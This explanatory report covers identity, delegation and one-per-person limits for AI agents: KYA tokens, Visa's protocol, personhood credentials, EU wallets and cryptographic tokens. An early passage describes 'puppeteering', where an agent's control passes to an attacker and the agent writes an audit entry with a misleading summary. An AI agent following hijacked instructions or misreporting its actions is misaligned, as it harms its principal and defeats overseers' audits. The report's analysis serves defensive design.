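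Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering. They argue that current identity systems can't detect that control has passed to someone else, or revoke trust in response. Trusted hardware wouldn't solve the problem, because it can confirm which program is running but not whose instructions the program is following. Dalugoda notes that an injected action with no matching entry in the delegation record would stand out in a later audit. But if the agent writes a normal-looking entry with a misleading summary, the protocol can't distinguish it from a legitimate one.

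So the token would establish that Ben authorized the agent to vote, but not that he authorized this particular vote. An investigator could still use it to learn whom to ask, which agent filed the ballot and what permission it had. Without a token, Ben and the hosting company could each deny any connection to the ballot.

Recording who authorized an agent does not settle who is legally responsible for its actions. South and colleagues explain that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that a third party reasonably believes the agent may perform, even if the principal never approved them. They also cite a dispute in which Air Canada denied liability for what its website chatbot had told a customer. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's service and held the company responsible. A verifiable token could reduce disputes about who gave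 permission, but South and colleagues consider it uncertain how agency law will adapt to autonomous systems. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for such systems.

The evidence is even weaker in long chains. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues knew of no deployed protocol that could prove which person authorized an action taken three or four agents down the chain. They cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility into communications between their agents.

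Tokens can also be copied. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A protocol called DPoP ties a token to a private key and requires a new signature with each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But Ana can still copy both the token and the key to 500 machines herself. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of instances could present one credential to inflate a vote or reputation score. Tying the credential to trusted hardware makes copying more expensive, though they note that people can replicate the hardware setup across machines.

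The 500 copies give Ana 500 ballots if the city counts requests or running agents, but only one if it counts the person in `sub`.

### A user identifier that counts and links

To count by `sub`, the city records the provider and user identifier for each ballot it accepts, and rejects any later ballot with the same pair. It checks both because two providers might give different people the same identifier. Ana's agents can have 500 different names and token numbers, but they all share `user-4821`, so only one ballot counts. In the earlier notation, *a* = 1 for that account however large *n* becomes.

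Like hashed user IDs, this limits accounts rather than people, so Ana can vote once through each provider the city accepts. Identity checks on the accounts, such as those by know-your-agent services, could help the city link her accounts, but only by collecting more information about her.

The same identifier that stops Ana from voting twice also connects her activities. If `user-4821` appears on a ballot, a library loan and a housing application, anyone who obtains those records can combine them into a profile without knowing her name. If one record includes her name, it identifies her in all the others. Agents can make such profiles much more detailed, because an agent may visit dozens of sites for a task that its principal would have done on two. Anyone with both the ballots and the provider's account records can also see how she voted.

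OpenID Connect has a partial remedy in pairwise pseudonyms, which South and colleagues recommend considering. The provider gives each service a different identifier for the same user, for example by hashing the user's account number with the service's name and a secret value. The city would see the same pseudonym on all of Ana's ballots, so it could still count her once, and the library would see an unrelated one.

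This works only if the tokens contain nothing else that identifies Ana across sites. If she signs all her delegation tokens with the same key, the city and the library can match her by that key even though her pseudonyms differ. They can also match her by an agent identifier that stays the same at every site. The city can also link her ballots across consultations unless her pseudonym changes for each one.

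The provider can still match each pseudonym to her account. South and colleagues warn that because providers mediate the logins, they could track an agent's interactions across services. A revocation check can reveal more, since whoever runs the address may learn which token the city received and when.

South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, a standard format for credentials that a user can present without contacting the issuer each time. With these, the provider sees less of Ana's activity, and she can reveal only selected facts. But if she reveals only that she is a resident, the city no longer receives the identifier it was using to count. It would instead need a nullifier that even the issuer can't trace back to her.

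## Know-your-agent checks in commerce and payments

Know-your-agent (KYA) checks tie an agent to a verified person or business before it may transact. A login can show that one account authorized several agents, but not who opened the account. Shops that take payments from agents often want to know who opened it, since they may lose both the goods and the money if a payment is fraudulent.

The name "know your agent" (KYA) comes from know-your-customer rules, which require banks to check who a customer is before opening an account, largely to prevent money laundering. "Know your business" is the equivalent check for companies. *The KYA Moment*, a payments trade article from PYMNTS, describes KYA as applying the same logic to software by establishing which agent is acting, who authorized it and within what limits.

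The analogy with bank customers fails when something goes wrong. A bank can sue a customer or close her account, and she can't easily become someone else. An agent has no legal liability, and if a shop bans one of Ana's agents, she can start another under a new name in seconds. The check therefore has to identify a person or company that can be held responsible for the damage. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) accordingly defines a principal as a legal entity, either a human or an organisation.

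However, companies use the term KYA for two different checks. Skyfire, which provides identity and payment services for agents, verifies the principal. According to *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025), Visa vets the AI companies whose agents shop for consumers, so its KYA process mainly checks operators.

### Skyfire: one verification for many agents

Skyfire's *Know Your Agent (KYA)* describes an optional verification process that requires a paid subscription. A user chooses an individual or organisation plan, completes the verification and consents to share verified details when a service requires them. All the agents she controls, whether they buy or sell, then inherit her identity and status, so verifying 500 agents takes her no more work than verifying one.

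Skyfire's *Identity Fields* explains that each seller lists the fields a buyer must have verified, and the buyer chooses which fields to put in a token. If Ana hasn't verified a field that the shop requires, Skyfire won't create the token and the purchase stops.

Suppose a shop takes $10 off each customer's first order, and Ana sends 500 agents to place one order each. Without a way to recognise her, the shop would give away $5,000. The token format that Agarwal, who works at Skyfire, and Jones have proposed would give the shop something like this, with the long values shortened:

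```
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000300,
  "jti": "b982...",
  "sub": "bb71...",
  "aud": "7434...",
  "tsi": "bc3f...",
  "tdm": "shop.example",
  "hid": { "id": "6d2f..." },
  "apd": { "id": "d330...", "name": "Acme Shopping Agents" },
  "aid": { "id": "7d88...", "name": "First Order Finder" }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) signs the token, which lasts five minutes in this example. The token describes the principal (`hid`), the platform that hosts the agent (`apd`) and the agent (`aid`), and `sub` stands for that combination of the three. `tdm` gives the shop's domain, while `aud` and `tsi` give the issuer's own codes for the shop.

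The shop makes the usual checks on the token's signature, times and audience, and also confirms that the issuer is on the shop's list of trusted issuers. The token is a bearer token unless the issuer has tied it to a key that the agent holds.

Ana's 500 agents each have a different `sub` and `aid.id`. But if they all run on Acme, they share one `hid.id`, because the draft requires an issuer to give a principal the same value whenever she uses the same platform at the same service. So the shop can give her one discount and refuse the other 499. It can also block her without blocking Acme's other customers, which it couldn't do with only an operator's signature.

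By default, the shop learns nothing else about Ana. The issuer may add her name, email address or phone number only if the shop needs it for the current action and she has authorized the disclosure. Her `hid.id` is a pairwise pseudonym, so each shop sees a different one. The agent's name is the same everywhere, however, and shops could still use it to link her purchases if she is the only person who uses that agent.

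Agarwal and Jones call this "pseudonymous, not anonymous". The issuer must keep a record of each token, including the service it was for and the identity check it relied on. In a dispute, the issuer can use that record to find Ana. Under the draft, local law decides how long the issuer keeps the records and when it must hand them to a court or regulator.

This design is newer than Skyfire's documentation. Skyfire's *KYA Token* lists no separate pseudonym for the principal. It lists an email address and doesn't mark it as optional, so a shop could recognise Ana's agents by that address but would also learn it. The documentation also allows the `verified` field to be false, so a shop that checks only whether the field is present could accept an unverified buyer. In the draft, `verified` may only be true.

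### Visa: approved agents and recognised shoppers

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, begins by identifying the agent. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants how to recognise "Visa-approved AI agents" by checking a signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants, or the networks that carry their traffic, check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa (2026) has since announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified.

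The signature uses the same format as Web Bot Auth. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the signature is bound to the merchant's domain and a particular operation, and includes timestamps and a session identifier. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes separate tags for browsing and paying, so a merchant can tell whether an agent is looking at a product or buying it. Cloudflare also rejects repeated nonces, which Web Bot Auth doesn't require.

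An agent can send three kinds of information, as Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* explains:

- its intent to look up or buy a specific product
- whether the consumer has an account with the merchant or has dealt with it before
- payment data, if the merchant's checkout needs it

If the consumer consents, Visa also lets the merchant receive the consumer's email address, phone number, loyalty number or Payment Account Reference, which identifies a card account without revealing the card number. Visa says merchants can use this data to pre-fill forms and let returning customers shop as if they had logged in. A merchant could also use it to build a detailed profile of the consumer.

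The merchant could use the same data to limit Ana's discounts. If her 500 agents all send the same account reference, the merchant can see that one card account is behind them. But if Ana has four cards, she can get four discounts. An approved agent may also not be acting for a legitimate customer, since, as the identity-check company Didit points out, the account instructing it could be stolen or belong to an invented person. Visa says its wider system deals with this by linking an authenticated consumer or business to the agent and its payment credential. A Visa executive calls this link a "root of trust" in PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*.

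Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on Web Bot Auth, according to Cloudflare (2025). Google's AP2 focuses more on what the user asked for. According to Didit, it produces signed records that link the user's intent to the checkout and the payment. These records could matter a great deal in a dispute.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose Ben asks an agent to buy a television that plays his old family videos, and the agent buys one that doesn't. If a thief had used Ben's card, Ben could tell his bank he never authorized the payment and ask for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. But Ben did authorize the agent, every identity check passed, and the merchant shipped what the agent ordered. Ben, the merchant and the agent's operator each have some reason to think another of them should pay.

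Mistakes like this may be common. Visa tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks in which the model had to find out what a simulated customer needed. The models failed 42.8% of runs, and even the best model failed almost 18% of its attempts. Across all models, 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, so in about 23% of all runs the model bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements or bought it without finding out what they were. The test doesn't yet cover checkout or payment, and Visa has an interest in the result because it sells controls for agent purchases.

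Payment limits can reduce the loss. In Lobo's example, a consumer tells an agent to buy certain shoes but spend no more than $100, and Visa's network checks the purchase against that rule. In the draft by Agarwal and Jones, a card credential works for only one buyer, one seller and one amount. These limits would stop Ben's agent from buying ten televisions, but not from buying one unsuitable television within his budget.

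Neither scheme's technical documentation specifies who bears the remaining loss. Visa claims that its protocol can reduce chargebacks from unauthorized transactions, but its developer guide and code repository don't assign liability for an authorized agent's mistaken purchase. Agarwal and Jones require issuers to keep evidence for disputes but don't specify who should win them. Better evidence may hurt Ben, because a merchant with proof that he authorized the agent has a stronger argument against refunding him.

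| | Skyfire's documented token | Draft by Agarwal and Jones | Visa's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the principal? | Skyfire or a verifier it uses | The issuer or a verifier it uses | Visa approves the agent; the cardholder's bank has usually checked the cardholder |
| Who sees the identity? | Skyfire; the seller sees an email address and any other details it requires | The issuer; the seller sees a pseudonym unless it needs more and the principal agrees | The bank; the merchant sees the details that the consumer agrees to share |
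| Can a seller tell that two agents have the same principal? | Yes, if they share an email address or other personal details | Yes, if they use the same issuer and platform | Only if they send the same consumer or payment identifier |
| Who bears the loss from misuse? | The token documentation doesn't assign it | The draft doesn't assign it, but the issuer keeps records for disputes | The developer guide doesn't assign it |

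### Announcements, pilots and actual use

Most of the public evidence about these schemes comes from the companies that sell them. In December 2025, Visa (2025) reported that agents had made hundreds of controlled purchases. In one closed pilot, Skyfire helped an agent from Consumer Reports demonstrate a purchase of Bose headphones. Visa predicted in the same release that millions of consumers would complete purchases through agents by the 2026 holiday season.

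By November 2026, Visa's Agentic Ready program had more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets, and more than 140 participants had joined a new phase for merchants and payment companies (Visa, 2026). These figures count participants, not purchases, so they can't confirm the forecast. The new phase is still a test. Vietnam Investment Review's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale AI commerce in Asia-Pacific* reports that participants will examine how to recognise trusted agents, which is the protocol's basic function.

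Consumers seem cautious too. Visa's September 2026 survey found that 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. Agarwal and Jones mention early production deployments of KYAPay tokens, but the token format is still an individual draft, and they leave the protocols for using it to other specifications.

### Counting one customer across several providers

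The draft's pseudonym is the closest these schemes come to a cap on each principal, but it is specific to one issuer, one platform and one service. If the shop accepts *I* issuers and Ana can use *P* platforms with each, she can appear under *I* × *P* pseudonyms. With a quota of *k* per pseudonym, the shop can guarantee only that *a* ≤ *I* × *P* × *k*. With three issuers, four platforms and a quota of one, Ana could get up to 12 discounts, worth $120.

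That is far better than losing $5,000, and it would be good enough for many shops. In a city consultation where 1,999 other residents vote once each, it would also cut Ana's share of the ballots from about 20% to 0.6%. But Ana would still cast more than one ballot, which breaks the city's rule of one per resident, and other residents could do the same. The city would also need extra evidence that each voter lives there, because the draft's standard fields don't include a home address.

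The shop could reduce the number of pseudonyms by accepting only one issuer and one platform, but customers who use other services would have to switch or lose the discount. It could instead require a name and phone number from everyone, which would help it match Ana across issuers but would also let shops link her purchases. Asking for the identifier of her identity check wouldn't be much better, because that identifier is the same at every shop and Ana might get a new one by repeating the check, which Skyfire lets users do at any time.

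An issuer is in a better position to count, because it knows which pseudonyms belong to Ana. It could refuse to give her a second token for the same offer, whichever platform she used. The draft doesn't require this, and the limit would cover only that issuer's tokens. To stop Ana from getting a second token from a competitor, the issuers would have to compare customer records or share an identifier for her.

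Counting this way lets the issuer see the same activity by Ana that a login provider would see, and the issuer and the city could together work out how she voted. This loss of privacy may be acceptable at a shop because it gives the shop someone to hold responsible, but in a vote it removes the secrecy that the pseudonym seemed to offer.

Even a single issuer must recognise Ana when she applies twice to count correctly. Skyfire ties verification to a user account, and its overview of KYA doesn't mention checking whether the same person has already verified another account. Ana might also verify a company she owns and appear as a second principal.

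## Establishing that each principal is counted once

If an issuer enrols Ana twice, she gets two quotas. Both credentials are genuine and neither exceeds its limit, so the city can't later tell her apart from two residents. In the earlier notation, someone who can enrol *e* times under a quota of *k* can get *a* = *e* × *k* inputs accepted. Cryptography can enforce *k*, but keeping *e* at 1 depends on the enrolment procedure. Even the clerk with the shuffled box of slips would count Ana twice if the residents' list had her under both her maiden and married names.

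### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. The credential has two requirements.

One requirement is that each issuer give a person at most one credential. The issuer must check at enrolment whether an applicant already has one, and must either set expiry dates or repeat the check periodically so that a stolen or transferred credential doesn't work forever. Part of the evidence has to come from something that happened offline, because software can convincingly fake a face on a video call but can't appear in person. A passport can serve as this evidence, since its holder once went through an in-person process to get it.

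The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. Ana appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms to each other or to her, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. Each service can still use a nullifier to recognize when the same credential returns.

When a person enrols, the issuer must record enough to recognise them if they try to enrol again, but it mustn't know which credential is theirs. Adler and colleagues suggest that an issuer could record that someone has used a particular ID number without recording which credential it issued in return. The issuer would also have to avoid keeping other information, such as the time of issue, that could link the two.

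Lost phones make this harder. If Ana reports hers missing, the issuer doesn't know which credential to cancel. If it gives her a new one and she was lying, she has two. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes and short expiry periods, but a credential that lasts 90 days leaves plenty of time to vote twice in a 30-day consultation. The city could have every credential expire the day before voting opens and replace no lost credentials until voting closes. That would hold Ana to one ballot, but it would also shut out anyone who really loses a phone that month.

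### Evidence that two applicants are different people

Adler and colleagues describe how an issuer can find duplicates using identity documents, biometrics or social connections. Many websites use a cheaper method, asking for something that people don't usually have many of, such as a phone number.

| Evidence | How the issuer finds duplicates | What the issuer learns | Who may be unable to enrol | What a second identity takes |
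|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | Looks for an ID number it has seen before | Usually a legal identity, at least during enrolment | People without the right document or device | A second document with a different number, or a good forgery |
| Iris scan | Compares the scan with all earlier scans | A permanent bodily identifier, but not necessarily a name | People who can't reach a scanner or don't want to use one | A way to fool the scanner, or a dishonest operator |
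| Social connections | Looks for suspicious patterns in who vouches for whom | Who knows whom | People with few connections | A second group of acquaintances |
| Phone number, account or deposit | Looks for the same number, account or payment source | Contact or payment details | People who lack the item or can't afford it | The price of another one |

How well an identity document limits each person to one credential depends on the body that issued the document, so a passport is better evidence than a library card. The credential issuer must also be able to tell that the document is real. Passport chips carry data signed by the state, and software can check the signature. A photo of a driving licence held next to a face is much weaker evidence now that AI can generate such photos. Someone with two nationalities can still have two genuine passports with different numbers, and so could be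 counted twice. The credential issuer could also compare names and birth dates, but it would then sometimes refuse a different person who shares them.

World, formerly called Worldcoin, looks for duplicates by scanning irises with a device called the Orb. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) gives World's own count of about 18 million verified people. Matching at that scale must be extremely accurate because the system compares each new applicant with everyone already enrolled. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a billion comparisons, it would turn away about 1.8% of legitimate new applicants once 18 million people were enrolled. Stricter matching reduces that figure but makes the software more likely to miss a returning applicant whose second scan looks slightly different.

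Iris scanning doesn't need a document, so it could reach people whom governments have failed to register. But Ana can't replace her irises if the data leaks, and everyone has to trust the scanner. Adler and colleagues note that publishing the Orb's schematics makes it more transparent without fully resolving whether a particular device can be trusted.

In a social-graph system, people whom the issuer already trusts vouch for newcomers. Their vouches are fairly good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that she hasn't enrolled before. Ana could enrol under one name with vouches from her choir and under another with vouches from her climbing club, without anyone who vouched knowingly lying. Adding a biometric check would help, but it might deter people who chose the system to avoid biometrics.

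Phone numbers and accounts are easy to check but also easy to buy. PACT, a proposal for anonymous credentials in web browsers, relies on things like accounts, subscriptions and phone numbers. Porcelli objects that getting another one costs an attacker no more than it costs an ordinary user.

Deposits can also be weak. If the city asked for a refundable $20 per ballot, Ana would need $10,000 for 500 ballots, but tying up that money for 30 days at 5% annual interest would cost her only about $41. If the city kept the money, the ballots would cost her $10,000, which a developer with a stake in the street might still pay. The $20 might also keep a poorer resident from voting.

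### The EU wallet in December 2026

The European Union is introducing a government-backed identity system that could support personhood credentials. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents. The wallet contains person identification data (PID), a signed record of the holder's identity. Porcelli reports that EU rules require the PID to be unique within the member state. He also cites a European Commission discussion paper that treats having a PID as enough to indicate a human user, provided there is a limit on how often each person can use it.

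Uniqueness in this sense distinguishes Ana from other people, but it doesn't limit her to one copy of the PID. States issue the PID to a particular installation of the wallet, and the technical framework allows several installations on one device. The uniqueness rule also applies to each member state separately, so someone with ties to two countries might have a PID from both.

If the city asked for the identifying data in the PID, it could recognise Ana whichever copy she used, but it would also learn who she is. Wallets must also be able to create a pseudonym for each site, which is more private, but under the current design a user can have several pseudonyms at one site, delete them and create more, so they wouldn't limit Ana to one vote. Porcelli notes that the framework keeps a limit on pseudonyms as a long-term requirement, but that no released wallet has one. Under his proposal, a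 registered issuer would check the PID and issue a limited number of anonymous tokens, but this depends on the same missing limit.

Most Europeans can't use a wallet yet. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide one and certain private companies must accept them a year later. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that only three of the 27 countries had provided one. In late November, Biometric Update's *Italy opens digital ID wallet to public with legally valid driving licenses* also counted three live wallets, in Denmark, France and Italy. Italy's wallet opened to the general public only on 23 November, between the two reports, so the two counts probably use different criteria.

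Most of the others will be late:

- Germany's wallet is due on 2 January 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Digital driving license to debut in Germany’s i-Kfz app in December*.
- Romania plans a public launch on 14 January, after a limited release in December that it hopes will meet the deadline, according to Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet*.
- Latvia expects to launch in the first half of 2027. One of its officials says that practically no country will be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).
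- The Czech wallet is due at the end of 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Wultra-led consortium wins Czech EUDI Wallet concession*.

Certification is behind too. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reports that the Commission's dashboard lists no national wallet as certified yet, and that an industry executive estimates meeting all the formal requirements could take until late 2027.

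An Italian city is probably best placed to try this soon, because Italy's wallet can hold a certificate of residence as well as proof of identity. The city would still lack an anonymous way to count each resident once.

### Three issuers, three ballots

Suppose the city accepts credentials from a state agency, an iris-scanning company and a bank. Each allows one identity per person, but they don't compare enrolments. Ana can enrol with all three and cast three ballots. More generally, if issuer *i* has a quota of *kᵢ*, the city can guarantee only that

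*a* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *kₘ*

for *m* issuers. Porcelli derives the same bound and points out that it assumes every issuer is honest and recognises each person. If the bank enrols Ana twice, its term doubles.

Adler and colleagues accept this because having several issuers lets people choose whom to trust, and they argue that three credentials per person are much less of a problem than 100. That seems right for a free trial or a discussion forum. One person with three ballots wouldn't change much in the consultation either, since Ana would cast 3 of 2,002 ballots, but an organised group could change the result. Suppose 1,200 residents oppose the street closure and 800 support it. If 201 of the supporters vote through all three issuers and everyone else votes once, the supporters win by 1,202 to 1,200.

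The city could avoid this by accepting issuers that serve different people. Two neighbouring towns that each enrol only their own residents would rarely both enrol Ana, unless she had a home in each. If the issuers serve some of the same people, they would have to find the duplicates together, and how much privacy people lose depends on what evidence the issuers use.

If all three issuers checked national ID numbers, they could share a list of numbers they had already seen. Each would then learn who had enrolled with the others, although some people may have chosen one issuer to avoid another. Sharing hashes of the numbers wouldn't help much, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all and look for matches. A separate service could instead compute the hashes with a secret key that no issuer has, and could do so without seeing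 the numbers. But an issuer would still learn that an applicant already had a credential elsewhere, and everyone would depend on the service to protect its key.

The problem is worse when issuers use different evidence, because an iris scan can't be matched against a tax number. To compare their records, the iris company would have to collect tax numbers, or the state agency would have to collect iris scans. Either way, people would give sensitive evidence to an issuer that didn't otherwise need it.

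Using several issuers can also weaken anonymity, even if the issuers never compare data. If a ballot shows which issuer signed the credential and only 12 residents get their credentials from the bank, the city can tell that each ballot with a bank credential came from one of those 12 people. Porcelli raises the same concern about national issuers in the EU, whose tokens would reveal the holder's country.

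### Counting agents or collateral instead

Counting agents is a poor substitute for enrolling people, difficult as enrolment is. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that an attacker can copy models and register valid identities at negligible cost. Their framework takes fingerprints of an agent's model and its behaviour, which can reveal that someone has secretly swapped the model. But these fingerprints can't be used to count people, because Ana's 500 agents might share a model with those of hundreds of other residents, or she might make a slightly different version for each agent. Ramil and colleagues therefore also bind each agent to a responsible human and to collateral pledged in advance.

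Counting operators gives the opposite error, because all the residents who use one platform would share a single ballot.

Collateral is more promising for some purposes. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys blockchain systems in which agents have registered identities and reputations and can lose money for misbehaving. It suggests that reputation or economic bonds may be enough for lower-risk agents that assist people. However, the supporting standards are still immature. Only 2 of the 13 standards in the survey that deal directly with AI or agents are final.

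In a marketplace, a bond gives a cheated customer something to claim, and it matters little whether one trader posted ten bonds or ten traders posted one each. But if each ballot in a vote required a bond, a person with ten times the money could cast ten times as many ballots. A bond also deters misconduct only if someone can prove it, and 500 well-formed ballots from one person may not look like misconduct.

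### Companies and their owners

Some mechanisms have good reason to admit organisations, such as a public funding round for small businesses. But Ana can set up 20 companies, and an issuer could correctly enrol each of them once because each is a separate legal entity. EU wallets will be available to companies as well as people, so all 20 might have state-backed evidence of who they are.

Beneficial-ownership records could help with this, because they name the people who ultimately own or control a company, often using a threshold such as 25% of its shares. If Ana openly owns all 20 companies, the records connect them to her, and an issuer could make them share one quota. The issuer wouldn't need to disclose her name in the funding round, although it would learn about all her holdings.

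The records are much less useful if Ana is trying to hide. She could keep 20% of each company and have friends hold the rest on her behalf, so her shareholding alone wouldn't put her on the record. Rules that also cover control through other means should still put her there, but only if somebody reports the arrangement truthfully or investigates it.

Merging companies by ownership can also penalize honest owners. Suppose a bakery and a bicycle shop are run by different people but share an investor who owns 30% of each. An issuer that merged every pair of companies with a common listed owner would give these two unrelated businesses a single quota. If it merged only companies with the same majority owner, the two shops would keep separate quotas, but Ana could avoid a merger by taking on a partner in each of her companies and reducing her share to 50%. Ownership records can supply evidence,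 but the mechanism still needs a rule for how much shared control makes two companies one participant.

For the street consultation, the city can exclude companies. The funding round could use ownership records to catch obvious duplicates and investigate large awards by hand. These checks would make cheating harder but wouldn't guarantee a strict cap.

### Exclusion, revocation and the power of issuers

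A requirement to prove uniqueness will exclude some real people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and warn that refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. A system based on the EU's PID would exclude anyone without a PID or a suitable device. Even eligible people may have to wait. Biometric Update reports that in Romania, holders of electronic identity cards will be able to enrol remotely from January, while holders of the older card will enrol in person from the second quarter of 2027.

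Supporters reply that wallets are voluntary. EU law forbids disadvantaging people who don't use one. The Latvian official interviewed in bb.lv's *Цифровые документы в телефоне откладываются* (2026) promised that residents could still get services in person, though he said this might not apply to businesses. Adler and colleagues add that existing systems exclude people too. They cite an estimate that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and some of them might find a personhood credential easier to get.

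A voluntary system is easy to arrange for a library card but harder for a vote. If residents can vote on paper or online, Ana could do both, and the city couldn't match her paper ballot to her anonymous online one. The city could prevent this by asking residents to choose before voting opens and denying an online credential for that consultation to anyone who requested a paper ballot. This would work only if the issuer and the clerk used the same list.

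Another objection is that a government could silence someone by revoking the identity behind their credential. In Porcelli's design, revocation would stop the holder from getting new tokens, but the tokens they already had would stay valid until the end of the epoch. A longer epoch gives the holder more protection from the state, but it also gives a thief more time to use stolen tokens. Porcelli acknowledges that the state would keep this power even in an ideal version of his system.

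Having several issuers partly solves this, provided they don't all rely on the same government document. Three private issuers that each check Ana's national identity card would all have to turn her away if the state cancelled it. But checking the same card would also be the easiest way for them to find duplicates. It's therefore hard for the city to have issuers that are independent of the state and can also readily compare enrolments.

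An issuer can also abuse its position. It might refuse certain applicants, choose which services may use its credentials, or issue credentials to people who don't exist. Fake credentials are a particularly serious risk in an anonymous system because the city can't ask to meet the people behind them. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits, open-source software and shared governance, and note that a financial interest, such as a link to a cryptocurrency, can complicate an issuer's incentives.

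The issuer could also publish how many people it has enrolled. If it reported 10,400 credentials in a city of 10,000 residents, something would be wrong. But if 7,000 residents had enrolled, the issuer could add 500 imaginary ones and report a plausible 7,500. An auditor could catch this by checking a sample of enrolments against real people. The issuer would need to keep enough information for this check, but it should never record which credential each person received.

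## Cryptography that limits use without revealing identity

Suppose the issuer has enrolled every resident exactly once. The city still has to accept only one of Ana's 500 ballots, and it shouldn't be able to work out which ballot was hers even if the issuer opens its records. Cryptographers have three main ways to do this. The issuer can sign a fixed number of tokens without seeing them. The holder can compute a value that must repeat if she exceeds her limit. Or a service can keep a balance for each holder that it can change but can't read.

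### Tokens signed unseen

David Chaum introduced blind signatures in the 1980s to make digital payments untraceable. He compared them to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature goes through to the slip inside, which the signer never sees.

Small numbers make the arithmetic easy to check by hand. All of it is modulo 33, so only the remainder after division by 33 matters. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and the 7 is its private key. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, because cubing undoes the seventh power.

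1. Ana's phone picks a random serial number, 5, and a random disguise, 2.
2. It multiplies the serial number by the cube of the disguise. That gives 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 7, so the phone sends 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that Ana hasn't had a token yet, raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the result, 28.
4. The phone divides 28 by the disguise and gets 14, which is the signature on 5.
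5. Ana's agent sends 5 and 14 with her ballot. The city cubes 14, gets 5, and accepts the ballot if it hasn't seen serial number 5 before.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the city has seen only 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't link the two pairs, however much computing power they have. A disguise of 10 would have turned serial number 4 into the same 7, and other serial numbers have disguises that fit equally well. Real keys have over 600 digits. Real serial numbers are 32 random bytes, so two people won't pick the same one by accident.

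Ana can copy her token to all 500 agents, but the city will accept it only once. For a quota of *k*, the issuer signs *k* tokens per person in each epoch.

Privacy Pass, an IETF-standardised protocol, uses tokens like these on the web. Mozilla traces it to 2018, when it let users of the anonymity network Tor skip some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) suggests a version for agents in which an AI platform lets each logged-in user collect, for example, 100 tokens an hour. The platform counts each user's tokens, and an issuer can stop trusting a platform that gives out too many.

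These tokens are simple and quick to check, but they have three limitations. The most serious for the city is that they aren't tied to a site. If Ana gets 20 tokens a day to visit 20 sites, she can spend all 20 at one of them. The city could ask the issuer to sign one token per resident with a separate key for the consultation, but the issuer would then learn who planned to take part.

Tokens also use bandwidth. Issuing one takes about half a kilobyte in the most common version, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. Nobody can cancel a particular person's unspent tokens, because nobody knows which ones they are, so they stay valid until the issuer retires its key.

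### Nullifiers and slots

A nullifier lets the holder make her own single-use values from one credential, separately for each site. It relies on a pseudorandom function (PRF), which mixes a secret with some other inputs. The same inputs always give the same output, but the outputs look random to anyone without the secret. The holder computes

*n* = PRF(*s*, *c*, *e*, *j*)

where *s* is her secret, *c* is the context, *e* is the epoch and *j* is a slot numbered from 1 to *k*. (Here *n* and *e* are the nullifier and the epoch, not the numbers of agents and enrolments that they stood for earlier.) She sends *n* with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer has enrolled *s*, that *j* lies between 1 and *k*, and that *n* is the correct output. The proof reveals neither *s* nor *j*.

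Such proofs can seem like magic, but a basic one takes only a few steps. This time the arithmetic is modulo 23. Ana's secret is 7, and she has published 2⁷, which leaves 13. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could work back from the 13 to the 7. To prove that she knows it:

1. Her phone picks a random mask, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The city replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone answers with the mask plus the challenge times the secret, 4 + 3 × 7 = 25.
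4. The city checks that 2²⁵ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave 8, so it accepts.

The answer doesn't expose the secret, because the mask hides it. Anyone who knew the challenge beforehand could have picked an answer first and calculated a matching opening message without knowing the secret, so a record of the exchange can't contain any information about it. But someone who doesn't know the secret can't prepare for every challenge. If she could answer two challenges for one mask, she could calculate the secret from the difference between her answers. The proof behind a nullifier combines many steps of this kind and doesn't reveal which resident's secret was used.

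Suppose a street forum allows three comments a day, so *k* = 3. With invented values, Ana's nullifiers might be:

| Slot | Street forum, Monday | Street forum, Tuesday | Library forum, Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 90ab | e2f4 |
| 2 | 04d9 | 5f38 | 1b6c |
| 3 | b35a | c7e0 | 8d02 |

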